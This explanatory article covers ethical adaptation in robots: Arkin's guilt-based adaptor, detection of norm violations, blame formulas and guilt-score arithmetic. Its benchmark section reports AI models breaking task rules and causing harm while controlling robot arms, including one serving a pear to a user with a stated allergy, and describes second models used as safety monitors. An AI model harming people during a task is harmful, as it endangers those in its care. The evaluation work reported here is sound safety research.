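# Ethical adaptation in robots: how a robot's controls and rules can change after it breaks a moral norm

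## What ethical adaptation is and where it acts in a robot's controller

Ethical adaptation means changing a robot's parameters, available actions or rules after it has broken a norm, to make it less likely to break the norm again. A norm is any standard of conduct that people expect the robot to follow, including laws, professional rules and local standards of decent behaviour. A violation is an act or outcome that breaks a norm, even if the robot could not have foreseen it.

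Suppose a care robot, while lifting an elderly man out of bed, grips his forearm too hard and leaves a bruise. No part has failed, the program ran as written, and the robot is due to lift another patient in ten minutes. Unless something in the robot changes before then, it will grip similarly thin skin with the same force.

Preventing the bruise is a separate task from adaptation. A filter that blocks any grip above a certain force acts before the robot grips, and it needs no record of the robot's past actions. Adaptation starts after the robot breaks a norm, either because the filter let the action through or because nobody had thought to write a filter for it.

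The line between ethical adaptation and ordinary error correction is less sharp. A gripper's motor controller compares the force it measures with the commanded force many times a second and corrects any difference. In the case of the bruise, that loop may have worked perfectly, since the gripper delivered the 32 newtons it was commanded to deliver. The mistake was in the command, but it counts as a mistake only by a standard (don't injure patients) that appears nowhere in the motor loop. Often a person has to point it out. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats human guilt as partly an error-correction mechanism triggered by other people's blame, and uses "machine guilt" for the internal state that prompts a robot to revise its picture of a situation in the same way. On that view ethical adaptation is a kind of error correction, which seems right. It differs from the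 ordinary kind in the standard that defines the error, and because somebody else may have to report the error.

The best-known design comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, described a prototype component that uses a stored quantity, which they called guilt, to alter what the robot does next. Their setting was the battlefield, but they believed the method would carry over to fields such as eldercare. The bruise example above is invented. Arkin's group tested its ethical components in a simulator of military missions, so its worked examples mostly involve weapons.

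### The control formula

Arkin's robots use behaviour-based control, in which the controller runs many small rules, or behaviours, side by side. Each behaviour turns sensor data into a suggested response. A slower planning layer above them, the deliberative system, handles the mission as a whole. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of course slides on Arkin's book about military robots, gives a very simple example of a behaviour that stops the robot if there is an obstacle and otherwise drives it ahead.

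Each stimulus is a pair (p, λ), where p is the kind of thing the sensors have picked up and λ is how certain the robot is of it. Below a threshold τ the behaviour returns nothing at all, so a faint impression of an arm produces no movement towards the arm. A robot with many behaviours then needs some way to turn many suggestions into one movement, and the formula for that is

ρ = C(G * B(S))

S is the list of stimuli at this moment. B is the list of behaviours, and B(S) is the list of responses those behaviours suggest to the stimuli. G is a list of gains, or weights, one for each behaviour, that multiply those responses. C is a coordination function that merges the weighted responses into a single response, ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is what the robot visibly does.

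There is more than one way to coordinate. Arkin, in *Moving Up the Food Chain*, sets two side by side: fuse the outputs of all the behaviours together, or let the behaviours compete so that the one with the highest priority wins outright. Suppose the care robot fuses. One behaviour, "hold firmly", exists so that nobody falls, and it puts out 40 newtons. Another, "yield to the body", puts out 8. With gains of 0.75 and 0.25 the grip comes to 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 8 = 32 newtons, which is the bruise. Set both gains to 0.5 and the same two behaviours, with the same patient in front of them, give 24. The numbers are made up, but they show how conduct can change although nobody has rewritten a single behaviour. (The robot also now holds the patient less securely, and a dropped patient is worse off than a bruised one.)

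Arkin uses C for both the coordination function and the constraint set, which is the list of prohibitions and obligations that the robot's actions must satisfy. The two are unrelated, and from here on C always means the constraint set.

### The constraint set and the four components

Each constraint in C is a small record that software can read. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) gives it seven fields: its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, whether it is active, a short description, a full description, a classification for sorting, and a logical form, which is the part the software evaluates. The paper's example is a ban on attacking cultural property, which originates in the laws of war. The robot may not fire if it has identified a target AND the target is close to a cultural landmark. A care robot's constraint might have the logical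 form "grip force above 25 newtons AND patient has fragile skin".

The group found first-order predicate logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", sufficient for military use because the laws of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly what a soldier must and must not do. They thought deontic logic, which deals directly with duty and permission, would suit healthcare better. So the constraint set may well be the hardest part to adapt from military use to healthcare.

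Arkin's architecture has four ethical components. One of them, the ethical governor, sits between the controller and the motors and checks each proposed action against C before the robot acts. It is named after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe bounds. The governor tests the prohibitions first and blocks the action if any of them applies. Otherwise, it looks for an obligation that applies and blocks the action unless it finds one, because permission alone is not a reason to kill. In one simulated mission, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a zone where it may fire. The controller would attack by default, but the governor suppresses the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and it reports this reason to the human commander.

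The governor recomputes its evidence on every cycle and keeps no memory of outcomes. If C and the evidence are the same on two occasions, it gives the same answer, even if the first answer ended badly. An adaptor fills that gap. For a weapon, doing nothing (the null response) is always permissible, so the governor can always fall back on it, but a care robot with a patient halfway out of bed does not have that option.

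Ethical behavioural control applies the same rules earlier, to each behaviour separately, so that no behaviour suggests a forbidden response and the governor has nothing to block. Briggs continues the steam engine analogy: "Don't shovel too much coal to begin with!" This is the least developed of the four components. In a passage that Briggs quotes, Arkin called his ideas for it initial thoughts that needed more research. His final project report to his sponsor, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), lists implementations of the other three components but none of this one.

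The ethical adaptor is the component that carries out ethical adaptation. In his 2010 talk *What's Next Indeed!*, Arkin says that if the robot turns out to have behaved unethically, the adaptor should change the system "to either prevent or reduce the likelihood of such a reoccurrence" and also "propagate it across all similar autonomous systems (group learning)". A nurse who bruises a patient learns something that her colleagues may each have to learn for themselves, whereas a lesson in software, sound or mistaken, could reach every robot of the same model overnight. The prototype is much more limited, since its guilt score belongs to one robot and builds up over one mission.

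The responsibility advisor advises the robot's operator of his or her responsibilities before a mission and monitors for violations during it. Its operator override lets a human set aside a restriction that the robot has imposed on itself. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presents a prototype of the pre-mission part.

According to Briggs, behavioural control and the adaptor work inside the formula, on the behaviours and the way they combine, while the governor works on ρ, the result. But the adaptor also acts at the output end, close to where the governor does its blocking, because the rule Arkin's group implemented shrinks the set of responses open to the robot once guilt passes a limit.

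### What can change, and in what order

The mildest change an adaptor can make is to a control parameter, a number that affects behaviour but is not itself a rule, such as a speed limit, a safety distance or one of the gains in G. Moving the care robot's gains from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.5 each is an example. Such changes can be as small as the designer likes and are easy to undo.

An adaptor can also remove actions. The care robot might lose its firm grip and keep a gentler one, or stop lifting altogether and still fetch blankets. The guilt prototype switches off weapons as the score rises, starting with the most destructive, and a robot with none left can still do reconnaissance. Removal is crude because the robot also can't use the action when it would do some good, but it is simple to verify because a weapon that is off can't hit anyone.

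Changing C has the widest effect. Once C includes a constraint about fragile skin, the governor enforces it even for patients the robot has not met yet. A constraint is probably also the easiest of these changes to pass on to other robots, because the same prohibition can apply to any robot that can recognise fragile skin, whereas a gain that suits one worn gripper may not suit another. But the governor checks every later action against C, so a bad edit to C does more damage than a badly chosen gain.

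Whichever of these the adaptor alters, the process runs as a loop. On the ward, detection might happen when a nurse reports the bruise or the robot's pressure log shows a spike. The adaptor then scores the event by severity, since a bruise should weigh less than a broken wrist. It makes a change, perhaps lowering the maximum grip force for the rest of the shift. At the end of the shift, people review what happened, and they reset the score, keep the change, undo it or replace it with a better one.

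Arkin and colleagues set out the first three steps as problems an adaptor has to solve: when guilt should accrue, how much should accrue, and how the robot should change its behaviour to express it. They leave the fourth step to an after-action review, which examines the event once the task is over. The order matters because a bruise that nobody notices gets no score, so even a careful scoring rule has no effect.

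### Why Arkin turned to emotion

None of this obviously needs emotion, since a designer could call the score a penalty counter without changing the arithmetic. Arkin took the idea of using emotion from his earlier robots, which had nothing to do with ethics.

In his 2005 chapter on those robots, Arkin separated motivations, which can lead an agent to form new goals, from emotions, which he saw as "concerned with modulating existing behaviors in support of current activity". Both change the parameters of existing behaviours. One of his examples is a small six-legged robot whose controller he and colleagues in Mexico City modelled on the praying mantis. The controller stored three numbers, for hunger, fear and sex drive, which all started at zero. Hunger rose steadily with time, twice as fast as sex drive, and dropped back to zero when the robot touched an orange object that stood for prey.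 Fear jumped from zero to a high value when a green object, the predator, came into view, and fell back to zero once it had gone. The robot moved strongly towards food when it was hungry and ignored food when it had just eaten.

Each of those numbers is an affective variable, a stored quantity that serves as an emotion in the controller. The term doesn't imply that the robot feels anything. Guilt in the ethical adaptor is also an affective variable. It differs from the mantis robot's fear mainly in how long it lasts, because the fear disappeared when the predator did, while the guilt score stays up after the event that raised it.

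For a moral robot Arkin needed to choose among moral emotions, and he took his list from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, starts from the idea that an emotion is moral if it is linked to the welfare of society or of people other than oneself. He then picks out two features that come in degrees. A moral emotion can arise when the person has no stake in what happened, as when somebody reads about an injustice to strangers, and it inclines the person to act in ways that help others or uphold the social order. A perfectly selfish creature would have no such emotions. Haidt sorts the main ones into four families:

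- other-condemning: contempt, anger and disgust
- self-conscious: shame, embarrassment and guilt
- other-suffering: compassion
- other-praising: gratitude and elevation (the uplift people feel at seeing someone behave well)

An adaptor deals with the robot's own conduct, which points to self-conscious emotions such as guilt and shame. Guilt attaches to a particular act, whereas shame condemns the agent as a whole. An engineer can work with guilt because a bad act has a time, a place and a set of parameters that produced it. According to a press account carried by Moral Machines (2009), a blog on robot ethics, Arkin considered remorse, compassion and shame before choosing guilt for much the same reason. It also helped that psychologists had already published a mathematical model of guilt with a threshold, which his group could adapt.

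Psychology gave Arkin a reason to want something like guilt in the controller, but he largely had to supply the mechanism himself. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he cites Allen, Wallach and Smit for the view that a truly ethical machine may need emotions at some level, and concedes that not everyone agrees that emotions guide moral judgement. In their joint paper, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner also grant that researchers know little about how guilt leads people to behave better.

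### The Army project and its survey

The architecture came out of a research project for the US Army Research Office. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin proposed it in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, much less than for any of his earlier defence grants. He thought the amount might reflect the Defense Department's level of interest in the subject. *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, by Arkin and Moshkina, divides the project into two questions, "What is acceptable?" and "What can be done?". A survey in the first year was meant to answer the first question. The second took up the other two years, one for design and one for building and testing what the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* page calls "an artificial conscience". The project was based on Arkin's hypothesis that robots could eventually behave more humanely in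 war than soldiers do. He filed his final report in September 2009 and said he did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use the result.

*Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) reports a survey on whether certain emotions would benefit a military robot. Among respondents, 59% agreed that sympathy would, 49% that guilt would, and 36% that fear would. Three quarters were against anger, which is surprising because Haidt counts it among the most typical moral emotions, along with guilt, compassion and elevation.

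These figures mainly describe the people who answered. Moshkina and Arkin received 430 usable replies to an online questionnaire, which they advertised in robotics newsletters, at conferences, in discussion groups and through press articles. Of the respondents, 54% had done robotics research, 30% had military experience and 16% had made policy, with some overlap. The remaining 27% were counted as the general public. Men made up 89% of all respondents. The researchers also wrote directly to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 replied. They say that the sample was self-selected and does not fully represent the groups they wanted to survey.

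Guilt was supported by 54% of the general public but only 40% of those with military experience, the people most likely to serve alongside such a machine. Sympathy had more support than guilt in all four groups. The project still implemented guilt because, as Arkin and his co-authors later explained, they had found too few cognitive models of compassion to program one.

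## How a robot can tell that it has broken a norm

Arkin's prototype can detect a violation in two ways. In self-assessment, the robot compares the harm it observes after an action with the harm it predicted. People can also tell the robot that it has done wrong.

### Observed harm against predicted harm

Self-assessment starts automatically whenever the robot fires a weapon. By then a part of the ethical governor, the collateral damage estimator, has predicted how much unintended harm the shot will do. Afterwards the robot estimates how much it actually did. Arkin and colleagues count three types of harm: noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and structural damage to civilian property. For each type, the robot registers a violation if

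d − d̂ > t

where d is the observed harm, d̂ ("d-hat") is the predicted harm and t is a threshold that the designer sets for that type. If t is zero for noncombatant casualties, one casualty more than predicted is enough.

A care robot could run the same test on bruises. Suppose it predicts that a lift will cause no bruise, its camera later measures one 3 centimetres across, and the threshold t is 1 centimetre. The difference of 3 centimetres exceeds t, so the robot records a violation.

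The main difficulty is measuring d. In the group's simulated mission, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm. Its sensors detect a badly damaged building nearby, but only the soldiers on the ground find the two dead civilians. The robot's estimate can draw on reports from ground commanders and other intelligence as well as its sensors, so even self-assessment depends partly on people. Without soldiers in the area, the robot would have detected the damaged building but not the deaths. The care robot has a similar problem, because a bruise can take hours to show, and by then the robot is in another room.

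A robot can also break a norm without causing harm. *Think and Do the Right Thing* (Scheutz and Malle, 2014) describes a home-care robot whose patient wakes in severe pain and asks for painkillers. The robot needs a remote supervisor's permission to give any medication, but the connection is down. Giving the drug, which is harmless here, would break the permission rule, while refusing would break the robot's duty to keep the patient's pain low. A test based on harm would not detect the broken permission rule, because the drug leaves the patient better off.

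To detect the missing permission, the robot needs to check a log of its actions against the constraint set C. Scheutz and Malle's software stores such a log, including the points where the robot looked for an alternative action or proposed to override a prohibition. Checking a log is probably more reliable than interpreting video, but it works only for norms that somebody has written into C. The governor has already applied these constraints to the facts it had, so the check is useful mainly when somebody overrode the governor or new facts have come in.

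### A test of surprise

The difference d − d̂ measures how far the harm exceeded the prediction, not how severe the harm was. If the care robot predicts a 3-centimetre bruise and causes one, the difference is zero and the robot detects no violation, even though the man's bruise is the same size as in the earlier example. If it predicts 5 centimetres and causes 4, the difference is negative. An estimator that always predicts too much harm would therefore never trigger the adaptor.

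Part of the answer is that a high enough prediction of harm, even an inflated one, should stop the robot from acting. Arkin's governor searches for a combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is likely to hit the target with little collateral damage, and it withholds fire if the damage would still be out of proportion. Suppose the care robot's governor refuses any lift with a predicted bruise above 2 centimetres. If the threshold t is 1 centimetre, every bruise above 3 centimetres must register, because no permitted prediction is high enough to hide it. In general, the hidden harm can be no larger than the governor's limit plus the threshold.

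That bound is only as strict as the limit on predicted damage, which Arkin's governor raises for more important targets. An inflated prediction can therefore hide the most harm on missions where commanders have agreed to tolerate a lot of it.

Expected harm can arguably be left out, because the laws of war allow a commander to accept some foreseen civilian deaths if they are unintended and in proportion to the military gain. A robot that correctly predicted such deaths may therefore have broken no norm. The scoring rule is stricter and counts noncombatant and friendly casualties whether or not the robot predicted them. But as the group describes the sequence, the robot calculates a score only after the difference test has been triggered. On that reading, a correctly predicted death adds to the score only if there was also some other harm that the robot did not predict.

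### Criticism from people

A robot can also learn from criticism that it has broken a norm, and this doesn't depend on its predictions. In the prototype, a complaint from an operator or other friendly personnel raises the guilt score directly, so a nurse could object to a bruise even if the robot had predicted it accurately. She could also object to actions that cause no visible injury, such as undressing a patient with the door open.

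The robot needs a way to receive the complaint, check who is making it and connect it with a particular act. If someone says "You hurt him this morning" and the robot lifted the patient four times that morning, it needs a log of times and grip forces to help identify the lift. Scheutz and Malle think that such robots must also understand the different ways people may blame them, and be able to explain and justify what they did. Explanation also helps with detection, because the critic may be mistaken. For example, a nurse who learns that the robot never touched a patient's bruised left arm may look for another cause of the bruise.

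A robot that relies on people's complaints can miss violations that nobody reports. Nurses are busy, and a patient with dementia may not remember what happened or be able to describe it. A lack of complaints may mean that the robot is behaving well, or only that there were no witnesses. The military prototype takes criticism from its own side, but the civilians it is meant to spare have no way to give it any. A hospital could also accept complaints from patients and relatives, but it would then receive more mistaken complaints and some made in bad faith.

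### Cause, fault and bad luck

A robot can't tell who caused a bruise on a patient's arm just by looking at it. Arkin's group defines d as the damage caused by the robot's own shot, which assumes that somebody has already separated that damage from damage done by others.

A robot can cause a harm that would have happened anyway, so the obvious test, whether the harm would have happened if the robot had acted differently, can fail. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the standard example. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy was waiting to throw his own rock if she didn't. Suzy broke the bottle even though it would have broken without her throw. The paper's definition of an actual cause, which comes from earlier work by Halpern and Judea Pearl, handles such cases by holding some facts fixed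 as they really were. If we hold fixed that Billy did not throw and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw counts as a cause.

The same reasoning works on the ward. Suppose an aide was ready to lift the man just as roughly if the robot had not. If we imagine the lift without the robot's grip, but keep fixed the fact that the aide did nothing, the man has no bruise, so the grip caused it. If he got the bruise from the bed rail the night before, he would have it however the robot gripped him, so the robot observed the harm but did not cause it.

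Causing harm is still not the same as being at fault. For that, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. They compare the act a with each alternative a′ that was open to the agent, using the probabilities as they stood before the act:

δ = max(0, P(harm if a) − P(harm if a′))

blame relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The extra cost is how much more effort, time or danger a′ would have involved than a, or zero if it would have involved no more. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger N is, the less the extra cost reduces blame. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

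The case of the bruised man can illustrate the calculation, using invented numbers and N = 10. The firm grip has a 30% chance of causing a bruise and no added cost. A softer, slower grip has a 5% chance and a cost of 2, and waiting for a second nurse has a 2% chance and a cost of 5. The blame for the firm grip is (0.30 − 0.05) × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.20 when compared with the softer grip, and (0.30 − 0.02) × (10 − 5)/10 = 0.14 when compared with waiting. The robot's degree of blameworthiness is the larger value, 0.20, and it should have used the softer grip.

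Now suppose the robot did use the softer grip and the bruise appeared anyway. The only safer alternative was to wait for the nurse, and the blame is 0.03 × 0.7, or about 0.02, so the bruise was mostly bad luck.

Arkin's test can't make this distinction. If a bruise would measure 3 centimetres, a well-calibrated robot predicts an average of 0.9 centimetres for the firm grip and 0.15 for the softer one. When the bruise appears, it exceeds these predictions by 2.1 and 2.85 centimetres, so the test detects a violation in both cases, and the difference is larger for the softer grip. Both are violations in the sense used here, because a violation need not be foreseeable. But the robot should change its grip after the firm one and probably change nothing after the softer one.

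The blame score depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who sincerely believes that a drug is safe for his heart patient because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had after reading them. Suppose the care robot never consulted the chart that mentions the man's thin skin, and so put the risk at 2% for either grip. It would be blameless by its own estimates but score 0.20 if the chart's figures were used. The people who deploy the robot have to decide which records it was supposed to consult.

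The formula also has practical problems. It requires the probabilities of harm for actions the robot did not take, and if the robot has just been surprised, its probabilities may be wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the choice of N is partly subjective. The formula also gives odd results for shared harm. In their example, fishermen together wipe out a fish stock, but each is judged nearly blameless because he justifiably believes that the others will overfish whatever he does. Several robots that wear down one patient's skin over a week of lifts would be judged nearly blameless for the same reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest also assessing the group as if it were a single agent, which seems natural for robots that run the same software.

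### Rare violations and false alarms

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that a robot breaks a norm once in every 1,000 acts, that its detector catches 90% of violations, and that it raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless acts. These are illustrative figures. Over 100,000 acts they give:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
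| Harmless acts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms (about 8%) are real. The rest are false alarms, which are so numerous because there are far more harmless acts than norm-breaking ones.

As a result, a score that only rises would mostly measure how long a robot had been at work. If each alarm adds 10 points and the robot loses the right to lift patients at 100, it reaches the limit after ten alarms. Alarms come about once every 92 acts, so this takes roughly 920 acts, during which the robot commits fewer than one violation on average. A robot that never broke a norm would get an alarm every 100 acts and reach the limit after 1,000.

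Arkin and colleagues defend their one-way rule by arguing that it makes the robot less destructive when outcomes are uncertain. That reasoning suits a weapon, but a care robot that stops lifting people because of false alarms leaves them in bed.

Detection is also easier for the military prototype because it assesses itself only after firing. If one shot in ten did more harm than predicted, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A care robot could similarly check only its riskier acts, such as lifts, and skip acts such as fetching blankets.

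Another remedy is to require a second opinion. If two independent detectors with the same error rates had to agree, 81 true alarms and about 10 false ones would remain, so 89% of alarms would be real, but missed violations would rise from 10 to 19. These figures depend on the detectors being independent, and two models that watch the same video from the same bad angle will tend to make the same mistakes. A nurse who looks at the patient is a better second opinion, but she would have to check about a dozen alarms to find one real violation.

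### How well current models recognise harmful acts

The most likely general-purpose detector today is a vision-language model, which takes in images or video along with text and answers in words. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark. They used generative models to turn injury reports from American hospitals into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, which people then labelled. In 94 of the videos, someone could realistically be injured, and the other 193 were harmless but potentially confusing.

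In the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the right type of injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. On video, accuracy fell by 40% for GPT-5, 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, and less for Gemini. Even in text, the models were worse at judging actions than situations. The top models scored 74% on whether an action was safe and 66% on how severe the likely injury would be afterwards. An adaptor has to answer questions like these, usually from video.

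A third part of the benchmark is closer to a test of norms. It pairs 164 images with rules about the robot's own body or task, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and the model must point to the objects it may handle. The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues then trained one of Google's robotics models on only 200 such examples, and it broke the rules less often than any of the major models, so at least some of this weakness is easy to train away.

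*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models specifically as monitors of household robots, using 438 simulated or generated videos. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged a hazard in 93.6% of them, GPT-5.1 in 75.1%, and InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, in 97.0%. Every video contained a hazard, so a model that always answered "dangerous" would have scored 100%, and these detection rates can't be compared with the 1% false-alarm rate in the example above. In 66.9% of the videos, Claude's warning came before the robot had visibly started to move towards the danger. An early warning may help a governor, but it is poor evidence that the robot has done anything wrong. Models also tended to overrate how severe a hazard was, which would inflate any score built on their judgements.

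Google's newer robotics models are better at following events on video. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model now detects spills and slips from raw video as they happen. It was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment of a key event, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. This should help a robot connect a harm with the act that caused it. The model was much less accurate at judging how far a task had progressed, placing 57.4% of video frames in the correct one of five progress bands. A spill is a failed task, but whether it also breaks a norm depends on what spilled and on whom.

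Much of the newer testing covers what a robot does before or during an act. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human when it is unsure. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that even for prompt intervention, tests of the full response time on real robots are missing.

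*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models on its own benchmark, RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a real robot arm. It measures whether models act safely when they control the arm. Without added safeguards, harm rates ranged from 9.06% for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 76.92% (10 of 13 runs) for Grok 4.7 on the real arm. These rates should not be expected in ordinary work, because the tasks are designed to create hazards and the count includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand.

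The same experiments suggest that current models can recognise many dangerous acts if they have the right information. Zhu and colleagues gave the controlling model a written safety policy and added a second model that checked the task, each action and certain irreversible steps against the camera images. GPT-6 Astra's harm rate in simulation dropped from 11.23% to zero over 276 runs. GPT-6 Astra safely finished 88.4% of tasks with GPT-6 Luna as the checker, compared with 80.8% with the faster checker, but each of Luna's checks took about 20 seconds, which is too slow to run before every movement. An adaptor that reviews a finished lift, with ten minutes until the next patient, would have time for such a check.

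A model judging whether a robot had broken a norm would also need to know what people had told the robot. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on a plate for a user who had mentioned a pear allergy in the previous round. A video would show only a robot serving fruit. Zhu and colleagues had people judge the outcomes of the runs by hand instead of using a model.

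## How a guilt score is calculated and what it switches off

After the robot registers a violation, the adaptor calculates how much it should count. Arkin's group took the formula for this from a model that psychologists Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck of the Catholic University of Leuven had fitted to teenagers' answers about guilt. Smits explains the model and the study behind it in *Item response models for self-report data on emotional responses* (2003).

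### A model of guilt in teenagers

The model belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical methods that psychologists mostly use to analyse tests. In a test, the chance that a pupil solves a problem depends on the gap between the pupil's ability and the problem's difficulty. In the guilt model, the gap is between how strongly a situation induces guilt and how much it takes to make a particular person feel guilty:

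logit(P) = a(β − θ)

P is the probability that the person feels guilty in the situation. Its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds P/(1 − P), is zero when P is one half and can otherwise be any positive or negative number. β is the guilt-inducing power of the situation. θ is the person's guilt threshold, so people who feel guilty easily have a low θ. The weight a is specific to the situation and controls how sharply P changes as β moves away from θ. When β and θ are equal, the person has an even chance of feeling guilty whatever the value of a.

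β is a weighted sum:

β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + … + τ

Each numbered β measures how strongly the situation prompts one component of guilt, the matching σ is that component's weight, and τ is a constant that adjusts the scale.

Smits and De Boeck found five candidate components of guilt in the literature and kept three: norm violation, worrying about what one did, and wanting to make up for it. They dropped responsibility because a small panel of judges agreed so closely about who was responsible in each situation that it looked like a fact about the situation, not a reaction to it. They dropped negative self-evaluation ("I did something bad") because it correlated at 0.98 with the sense of having violated a norm, so the data could not separate the two.

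The weights come from 268 questionnaires that high school students aged 17 to 19 completed about ten short stories. In one story you pass on a friend's secret, and in another you copy a classmate's homework. The students said whether they would feel each of the three components and whether they would feel guilty. The estimated weights were 0.245 for norm violation, 0.591 for worrying and 0.300 for wanting to make amends, with τ at −0.082.

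One of the stories is about a break-up. You leave someone you were never really in love with, and then find out that he or she took the relationship very seriously. The three component values for this story are −0.245, 0.507 and 0.089, which gives

β = (0.245 × −0.245) + (0.591 × 0.507) + (0.300 × 0.089) − 0.082 = 0.184

The weight a for this story is 2. A student with a threshold of 0 therefore has a logit of 0.37, or a 59% chance of feeling guilty. The same student has a 90% chance of feeling guilty about the betrayed secret and a 10% chance of feeling guilty about leaving a brass band that taught them the trumpet for free. A less guilt-prone student, with a threshold of 1, has a 54% chance of feeling guilty about the secret.

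The model fitted these answers well, but Smits and De Boeck warned against generalising from ten stories and such a narrow age group. The students were also only predicting how they would feel. More important for an engineer, the model doesn't cover what people do once they feel guilty, or how guilt over one act adds to guilt over another, so Arkin's group had to supply both.

### From a probability to a number of points

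Arkin and colleagues removed the logit and kept the right-hand side:

Guilt = a(β − θ)

The result is no longer a probability. It is an amount of guilt, which the adaptor adds to a running total. Nearly every symbol changes its meaning along the way:

| Symbol | In Smits and De Boeck's model | In the ethical adaptor |
|---|---|---|
| β₁, β₂, … | How strongly the situation prompts norm violation, worry and the wish to make amends | Amounts of four kinds of harm |
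| σ₁, σ₂, … | Weights estimated from students' answers | Weights chosen by the designer, from 0 to infinity |
| τ | A constant estimated from the same answers | A value derived from the operator's input |
| θ | A person's guilt threshold | A guilt threshold set for each robot at the start of the mission |
| a | How sharply the probability responds to the gap between β and θ | A factor from 0 to 1 that falls as the mission becomes more important |

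The group kept little of the psychology beyond a weighted sum and a threshold. Worrying had the largest weight in the students' answers, but the adaptor has no counterpart to it or to the wish to make amends. So the Leuven study isn't evidence that the adaptor's weights are right, or that a robot with such a score will behave as a guilty person would.

The change also means that a β below θ would produce a negative amount of guilt in the adaptor, whereas in the original it means only that the person probably won't feel guilty. The score is supposed only to rise, so the program has to treat negative amounts as zero. And because the formula subtracts θ from every event separately, a robot with a threshold of 10 could cause any number of harms worth 10 points or less without its score rising.

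The four kinds of harm, with the weights from the group's test mission, are:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Structural damage to civilian property beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

Military necessity here means how much destroying the target matters to the mission. The factor a is 1 for low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

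These weights reflect some strong moral judgements. A single friendly casualty is enough to disarm the robot, while a noncombatant death within the permitted number adds one point and a unit of excess damage to a building adds 25. The design is meant to protect noncombatants, yet it reacts most strongly to deaths on its own side. This makes some sense because a commander may lawfully accept some civilian deaths, but nobody plans to shoot friendly soldiers, so a robot that does is probably malfunctioning. However, the same is probably true of a robot that kills many more civilians than it predicted.

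### The published mission

In the test mission, a robot helicopter patrols between two zones where it may attack enemy fighters. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun (an automatic cannon). The maximum guilt score is 100. The mission has medium necessity, so a is 0.75.

In the first zone the helicopter bombs an enemy unit. This is the strike described earlier, which unexpectedly killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a building. The adaptor calculates

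0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

The guilt score is now above the limit for bombs, so the adaptor switches them off and the mission continues. In the second zone, the helicopter has to use its missiles. It again kills more noncombatants than it predicted, the score reaches 100, and the adaptor switches off the remaining weapons.

The sum leaves out both θ and τ, so it is correct only if both are zero. It also assumes that zero times infinity is zero, which is not a rule of arithmetic. In the standard number format that most computers use, zero times infinity gives a special value called "not a number". A test of whether that value is greater than 100 is always false, so a program that followed the formula literally would never switch off a weapon. Replacing infinity with a finite weight a little above 200 would avoid this problem and still take the score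 past 100 after one friendly casualty, even on the most important missions.

A bigger uncertainty is how to count the excess deaths. Arkin and colleagues define the component with a weight of 50 as the number of noncombatant casualties beyond those allowed. If the rules allowed none, both deaths were in excess and the component should be 2. The worked sum uses 1 because the group treats the outcome as "an underestimate of a single magnitude", which seems to mean one step on a coarse scale. With a count of 2, the first strike would score 0.75 × (2 + 100 + 25) = 95.25, putting the helicopter within five points of losing all its weapons after one bomb.

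The group doesn't show its calculation for the missile strike, which must have added at least 42.25 points to bring the score to 100. One civilian death and one step of excess casualties would add 0.75 × (1 + 50) = 38.25 points, for a total of only 96. Reaching 100 would take seven deaths with the same one-step excess, a larger underestimate of casualties, or some excess damage to buildings. Adding one step of building damage to the one death and one-step excess would raise the strike's points to 57 and the total to 114.75. The published description mentions only "additional noncombatant casualties", so readers can't check the calculation that disarms the robot.

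### How the score switches weapons off

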